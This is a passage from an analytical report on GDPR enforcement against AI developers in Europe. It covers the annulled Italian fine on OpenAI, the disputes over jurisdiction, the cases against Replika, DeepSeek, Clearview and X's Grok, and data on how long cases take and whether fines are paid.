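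The Garante argued that this applied only to ongoing infringements. It had sent those parts of the file to Dublin and kept the ones it regarded as finished before February 2024. The judge pointed out that the EDPB's opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing infringements, which does not exclude finished ones. She also objected that a court would have to examine the merits to classify each infringement before it could say which authority was allowed to bring the case. Other national authorities that had opened investigations into OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland.

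She accepted OpenAI's first ground and did not examine the other nine. No European court has therefore decided whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully, and the judgment is not evidence that it did. Canadian regulators ruled on the merits under their own law, finding in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land (2026).

### Whether anyone can still judge the launch of ChatGPT

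Christakis and the Italian lawyer Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the ruling may have left no authority with power over ChatGPT's launch. The judge explained why Italy lost jurisdiction but not how Ireland could gain it. An authority takes the lead on a company because the company is established in its country, and OpenAI was not established in Ireland at the time of the launch. The clearest example is the breach notification, which the GDPR requires within 72 hours. OpenAI's deadline expired around 23 March 2023, and it incorporated its Irish subsidiary on the 24th.

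Critics also see a method that other companies could copy. A foreign developer could launch across Europe without an office, wait for the investigations, and open an office in a country of its choice shortly before the first fine. Every pending case would then have to stop.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm takes the opposite view in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). It considers the ruling consistent with earlier Italian case law, which let the Garante fine companies that had some organisation in Italy. It says the case "merely changes hands" and the DPC will presumably deal with the alleged infringements. The judge's rule also lets a company tell from the date alone which authority it must answer to, and makes it less likely that two authorities will punish it for the same conduct.

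The judge's reading of the opinion is defensible, because the text refers to any pending proceeding. But the opinion is guidance, as she acknowledged, and ADVANT Nctm uses "presumably" on the point that Christakis and Monga dispute. The DPC can clearly examine how OpenAI trains its models today, which limits the damage. If there is a gap, it covers the months when ChatGPT had the fewest safeguards.

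The CJEU could settle the matter if a national court asked it to. An appeal to Italy's highest court would give that court a chance to ask, and such appeals can succeed. GALA's *Enel vs Garante case* explains that the court has already reversed a Rome ruling that annulled a fine of more than €26 million on the energy company Enel. By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public sign of an appeal by the Garante or an Irish decision on OpenAI.

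### Replika, DeepSeek and Clearview AI

Christakis calls the OpenAI decision the only final one in Europe on "the period of the launch of generative AI to the public". But in April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the AI companion app Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal ground for processing personal data, that its privacy notice was inadequate and that it did not check users' ages. The Garante also opened a separate investigation into the training of the model.

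The two statements are compatible only if Christakis means the launch of ChatGPT and its immediate rivals, as the rest of his article suggests. Replika had been available since 2017. His remark is wrong as a claim about generative AI in general.

Like Luka, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had no EU establishment. Its chatbot became popular in January 2025. When the Garante asked what DeepSeek did with Italians' data, the company replied that EU law did not apply to it, and the Garante ordered it to stop processing the data. That June, the Berlin authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The Italian ban was still in place in March 2026, and by Christakis and Monga's count, a dozen authorities were investigating DeepSeek in parallel.

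Clearview AI is an extreme example of how hard it can be for European authorities to enforce fines against a foreign company. The American firm copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells the police a tool for identifying people in them. The French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview denies that the GDPR applies to it and has largely not paid. It has no office in Europe, and no assets there that an authority could easily seize.

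A ban works better than a fine against a company based outside Europe if it needs European customers. DeepSeek wants people in Italy to use its chatbot, so a ban there deprives it of users. A ban has less effect on Clearview, which needs Europeans' faces only as data and can copy them from abroad.

### Ireland, X and Grok

In 2024 X used the public posts of its European users to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the country's High Court for an urgent order against X, which no lead authority had done before. On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X made the commitment permanent in September, and The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against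 X* reports that the DPC then closed the case.

noyb, which had complained to nine other authorities, objected that the DPC had not dealt with the core violations, according to Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch 'illegal' AI training plan*. Later events support the objection. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X may lawfully train Grok on public posts, the question that the settlement had left unanswered. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users apparently made with Grok.

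Neither inquiry seems to have produced a decision yet. The DPC has also been examining whether Google followed the rules on personal data when it developed its PaLM 2 model, according to Finextra's *Google PaLM 2 AI model under scrutiny by Irish watchdog*. Google has since replaced that model several times.

### Complaints, fines and the length of cases

Between 2018 and 2023, 1.3% of GDPR cases across Europe ended in a fine, according to EDPB figures that PPC Land cites. This low share doesn't necessarily show weak enforcement, because many complaints concern small matters that a letter can resolve. Portugal's record in 2025 is harder to defend. Its authority opened 3,201 cases and issued two fines, totalling €47,000. It blames a procedure that still requires paper originals.

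The large sums come from a few cases. Authorities across Europe imposed €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, and Ireland accounted for 46% of that, almost all from one decision against TikTok. Companies often do not pay for years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has imposed about €4.5 billion in total and received barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable, and companies appeal against the largest ones. Most of the unpaid money therefore depends on pending court decisions, and the DPC may still collect much of it.

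Some of the money fined under the GDPR will not be collected. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites a count by the consultancy Alliance Risk of €7.1 billion in fines since 2018, of which €2.8 billion has been annulled or is being contested. The €2.8 billion figure looks low, since more than €4 billion is unpaid in Ireland alone. Days before the OpenAI ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, which was the largest in Europe when Luxembourg's data protection authority imposed it in 2021. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the authority had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate.

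In its latest large case, the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million on 21 September 2026 over its use of location data. The DPC had opened the inquiry more than six years earlier, in February 2020, after complaints from consumer groups including BEUC. It found that Google had processed the data unlawfully and kept them for too long, so the limits on storage do have some force once an authority reaches a decision. The table compares this case with the ones against AI companies.

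| Action | Began | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT | March 2023 | Service returns with changes, April 2023 | 4 weeks |
| Ireland takes X to court over Grok | August 2024 | X gives up the disputed data, September 2024 | About a month |
| Ireland questions Meta's training plan | March 2024 | Training starts with more safeguards, May 2025 | 14 months |
| Italy investigates and fines OpenAI | March 2023 | Fine in November 2024, annulled in March 2026 | 3 years |
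| Ireland investigates Grok's training | April 2025 | Apparently still open | 20 months so far |
| Ireland investigates Google's location data | February 2020 | Fine in September 2026, not yet payable | 6 years 7 months |

The quick results all came from a threat to stop a product or a launch. AI companies replace their models within months, so a fine issued after six years applies to a product that no longer exists.

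### How the one-stop shop shapes the result

The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities concerned may object. If they cannot agree, the EDPB decides the dispute. In the WhatsApp case, other authorities objected to the DPC's draft and the EDPB required a much higher fine, which the DPC set at €225 million in 2021. The other authorities can therefore correct a lenient decision, but they can do little until the lead authority has drafted one. noyb filed a complaint about Meta's use of sensitive data on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC, which had refused to investigate part of that complaint.

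noyb accuses the DPC of having in practice not enforced the GDPR against large American companies, and it criticised Ireland for appointing Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as one of its three commissioners in 2025. A year later she and her two colleagues signed the Google decision. That proves little about how she would treat Meta. Still, the DPC imposes the largest fines in Europe, and the evidence for its slowness is better than the evidence for its bias.

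The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule gives companies a reason to choose their regulator, but critics tend to overlook that it also keeps national authorities from acting separately. Without it, Meta would have faced some thirty authorities over its training plan. The dozen parallel investigations into DeepSeek have not produced a common result.

A new regulation on cross-border cases, which the Council adopted in November 2025, is meant to speed up the procedure. It gives the lead authority 12 months for a simple case, 15 for a normal one and up to 27 for a complex one. Authorities will also have to share a summary of the main issues early, so that disagreements come up before the lead authority has finished its draft. The deadlines apply only from April 2027, and even the longest is about a third of the time that the Google inquiry took.

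The regulation does not shorten appeals, which are holding up most of the money from fines. Critics also fear that it will add work. PPC Land reported in 2025 that the draft would create about ten types of procedure.

### What changed without a fine

Most of the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) work on AI happens before a product launches, in talks that companies enter voluntarily. The DPC (2026) reports that it discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, including some from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and X. Most of these talks ended in recommendations. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) likens these talks to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out a product under supervision.

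Enforcement has had some visible results. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked for more information. Meta also paused before training AI on its users' posts, which led to clearer notices and a better objection form.

In the most recent example, several companies had planned to train their models on private messages that AI agents could read in users' email and messaging accounts. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) announced that the companies had committed not to do so. It stated that such training does not comply with the GDPR and intrudes on people who have never used the agent. This commitment protects someone like Karim, whose friend told ChatGPT about his illness, better than any consent form, because he does not have to know that the agent exists.

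A few weeks earlier, X had suspended training already under way on data about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report, says the DPC had asked X to stop.

These changes protected people sooner than a fine would have. But the December statement does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether they keep their commitments. Competitors that were not involved learn little about what the law requires, and a company that dislikes the DPC's interpretation can agree to a narrower plan without a court testing that interpretation. Christakis similarly distinguishes engagement that improves particular practices from formal decisions that set a precedent.

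### A model that fails, or one that nobody has tried

Critics of the GDPR can cite this record as evidence against the model. Authorities have had more than eight years, and the only fine over ChatGPT's launch is no longer in force. On this view, the rules themselves are the problem. Weighing a company's interest against the rights of millions of people gives no clear answer, so cautious authorities prefer to negotiate, and those that take a harder line risk losing in court. A fixed limit, such as a ban on training on private messages, would leave less room for dispute.

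Defenders reply that courts have not yet had to apply the rules to AI training. The Rome judge did not rule on them, and the Luxembourg court mostly upheld the findings against Amazon. When an authority threatened something that mattered to a company, as Italy did in 2023 and Ireland in 2024, the company gave way within weeks. French websites added refusal buttons after the CNIL penalised Google and Meta. Companies also changed their behaviour without being fined. The studies of the GDPR's compliance costs found that European firms cut the data they stored.

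The GDPR's defenders have the stronger argument on procedure. Late fines, unpaid fines and disputes over jurisdiction result from the one-stop shop, the courts and the limits of European power abroad. A country could adopt the GDPR's principles without most of these problems. Brazil did, and its single authority suspended Meta's training within days.

Stricter enforcement would not necessarily produce the result that privacy campaigners expect. The Cologne court sided with Meta after a summary review of the legal ground for its AI training. Vague rules also slow enforcement, because an authority needs more evidence to show that a balancing test went the wrong way than to show that a company broke a ban. The Irish inquiry into Grok's training is probably the best test now under way, because X has a European headquarters, nobody disputes the DPC's jurisdiction, and the inquiry covers the lawfulness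 of training on public posts.
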